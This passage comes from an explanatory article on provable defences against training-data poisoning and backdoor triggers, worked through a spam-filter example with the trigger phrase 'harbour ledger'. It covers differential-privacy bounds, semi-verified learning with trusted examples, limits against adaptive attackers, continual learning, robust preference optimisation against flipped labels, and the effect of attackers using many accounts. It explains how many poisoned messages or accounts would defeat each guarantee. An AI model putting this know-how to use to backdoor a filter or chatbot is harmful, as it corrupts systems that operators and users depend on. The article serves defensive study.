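|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.7% | No limit |
| 1 | 2.7% | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means the formula gives more than 100%. The guarantee covers triggers because it applies to everything the trained model might do. But to limit the effect of all 50 messages, the company would need a very low ε, which requires a lot of noise.

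Clipping with ordinary bell-curve noise gives a slightly weaker guarantee, which adds a small allowance, δ, to the probability. Ma and colleagues proved that this allowance can let an attacker with enough poison succeed completely. In their experiments, attacks did less damage than the theoretical limit, so these figures may understate the real protection.

Repeated retraining can also weaken the guarantee. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that this happens gradually as an operator reapplies the method. Suppose each message stays in the training data for four rounds at ε = 0.1, and training for each new filter starts from the previous one. By the simplest calculation, the four limits add up to ε = 0.4. Ten poisoned messages could then raise the 1% chance to 55% instead of 2.7%.

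Studies disagree about how much accuracy language models lose when trained with differential privacy. *From Models to Services* reports that private fine-tuning comes close to ordinary fine-tuning on several tasks when developers train a small set of parameters in large batches. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), clipping and noise cut a language model's average over seven scores from 7.69 to 3.69. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested the method while training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 maths problems and judged it far from practical because of the lost accuracy and extra computing. These papers studied privacy or attacks by a server, so they don't show how well the method stops hostile users. A setting that preserves accuracy may also have too high an ε to limit the effect of even ten poisoned examples.

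### What a few trusted examples can prove

A trusted set is most valuable in theory when most of the live data may be poisoned. Suppose half of a product's ratings cluster around 2 and half around 8, and one group is fake. Nobody can tell from the ratings alone which group is genuine, but a single verified rating of 8 would probably be enough to identify it.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) builds a general method on this idea, called semi-verified learning. The algorithm produces a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. The operator then uses verified examples to choose among them. The number of verified examples required grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so choosing among 1,000 answers takes about three times as many as choosing among ten.

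The list can be short because hostile data can't move the answer far unless it differs substantially from the honest data. When it differs that much, the algorithm can separate it into a group of its own.

When half or less of the live data is honest, the possible error in estimating an average is roughly σ/√h, where h is the honest share and σ measures the spread of the honest data. This gives 2σ when a quarter of the data is honest and 10σ when 1% is. If the operator has 100 trusted examples, each containing 10,000 independent measurements, averaging those examples alone would typically give an error of σ√(10,000/100), or 10σ. Live data that is three-quarters hostile can therefore cut the error from 10σ to 2σ, ignoring constant factors.

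More live data doesn't remove the remaining error. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) explains that the error in such results typically depends on the share of examples that are honest and doesn't shrink as their number grows. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) reports that earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists of candidate answers, so the answer chosen using the trusted data was inaccurate too.

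The theory by Charikar and colleagues covers convex (bowl-shaped) losses, so it doesn't apply directly to neural networks. It also offers little protection against "harbour ledger", because the trusted set can't be used to choose between two candidate filters that differ only in how they treat that phrase.

### Attackers who watch each update

Many guarantees assume the attacker prepares all the poison before training starts, but a user of a deployed system can watch each new version and adapt. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on what attackers who see every update can do. These limits apply when each incoming example has a fixed chance of being hostile and hostile examples stay within a set range.

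A simple case shows why a limit can hold over any number of rounds. Suppose a system keeps a running average and moves it a little towards each new value. If an attacker supplies 2% of the values and none of these is more than 10 away from the true average, the attacker can shift the estimate by at most 2% of 10, or 0.2, on average. More rounds don't raise this limit, because the other values keep pulling the estimate back.

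Bose and colleagues calculated similar limits on the long-run error of linear classifiers when 1% to 5% of the data was poisoned. None of the attacks they tried pushed the error above these limits. They also applied the method to a simple reward model, which used text features from BERT to score how helpful a chatbot's answers were. They left deep networks to future work.

There may be no guaranteed limit when hostile data can imitate a real change in what users send. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) studied models that learn from each new batch while a penalty keeps them close to the previous version. They proved that if an attacker shifts the data in a constant share of rounds, such as one week in every ten indefinitely, no choice of penalty can guarantee that the model reaches the best possible accuracy. A penalty strong enough to block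 the poison can also stop the model from learning.

The model can recover if the attacker poisons only a limited number of rounds. Hu and Duan's defence rejects a whole round if it produces a suspiciously large change. However, an honest round that corrects a poisoned model also produces a large change. Their check compares the two latest updates in a way that cancels the influence of earlier rounds. The theory covers attacks on overall accuracy, so it doesn't show that the defence would detect a backdoor.

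Researchers have also begun to prove limits for training on human preferences. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) removes or reduces the weight of the K response pairs with the most influence on training. It limits how far K reversed preferences can distort the training gradient, including the distortion from discarding honest pairs. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) covers privacy and corrupted labels together. For one restricted kind of corruption, its error limit shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons. Neither result directly limits how often a trigger would work on a backdoored chatbot.

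### When one attacker has many accounts

Whether fake accounts can defeat a guarantee depends on whether it limits messages or accounts. In the basic vote, k is a number of messages, so 50 messages use up the same amount of the limit whether they come from one account or 50. The company could instead make k a number of accounts by putting all of an account's messages in the same slice. A 200-to-50 vote among 250 filters would then survive 74 hostile accounts, however many messages each one sent, but 76 could reverse it.

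The company can make the same change to differential privacy by clipping each account's total contribution instead of each message's. Fifty poisoned messages from one account would then count as one change, but messages from 50 accounts would still count as 50 changes, which at ε = 0.1 is enough to remove any limit in the "harbour ledger" example. Clipping by account also reduces what the filter learns from honest people who report a lot of spam.

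Semi-verified learning weakens more gradually. If an attacker with thousands of accounts adds 810,000 hostile messages to 90,000 honest ones, the honest share falls to 10% and the error limit rises to about 3σ. The attacker would have to send about 8.9 million hostile messages to raise the limit to 10σ.

Extra accounts make no difference to Wang and Feizi's guarantee. An attacker who uses 10,000 accounts for a week can still corrupt only one of the 24 weekly filters, provided that the company records when each message arrived and the attacker can't change the date. An attacker with a single account who sends one poisoned message every week is more dangerous here. As far as the proof shows, each message could corrupt that week's new filter, so the attacker could control a majority of the filters after 13 weeks.
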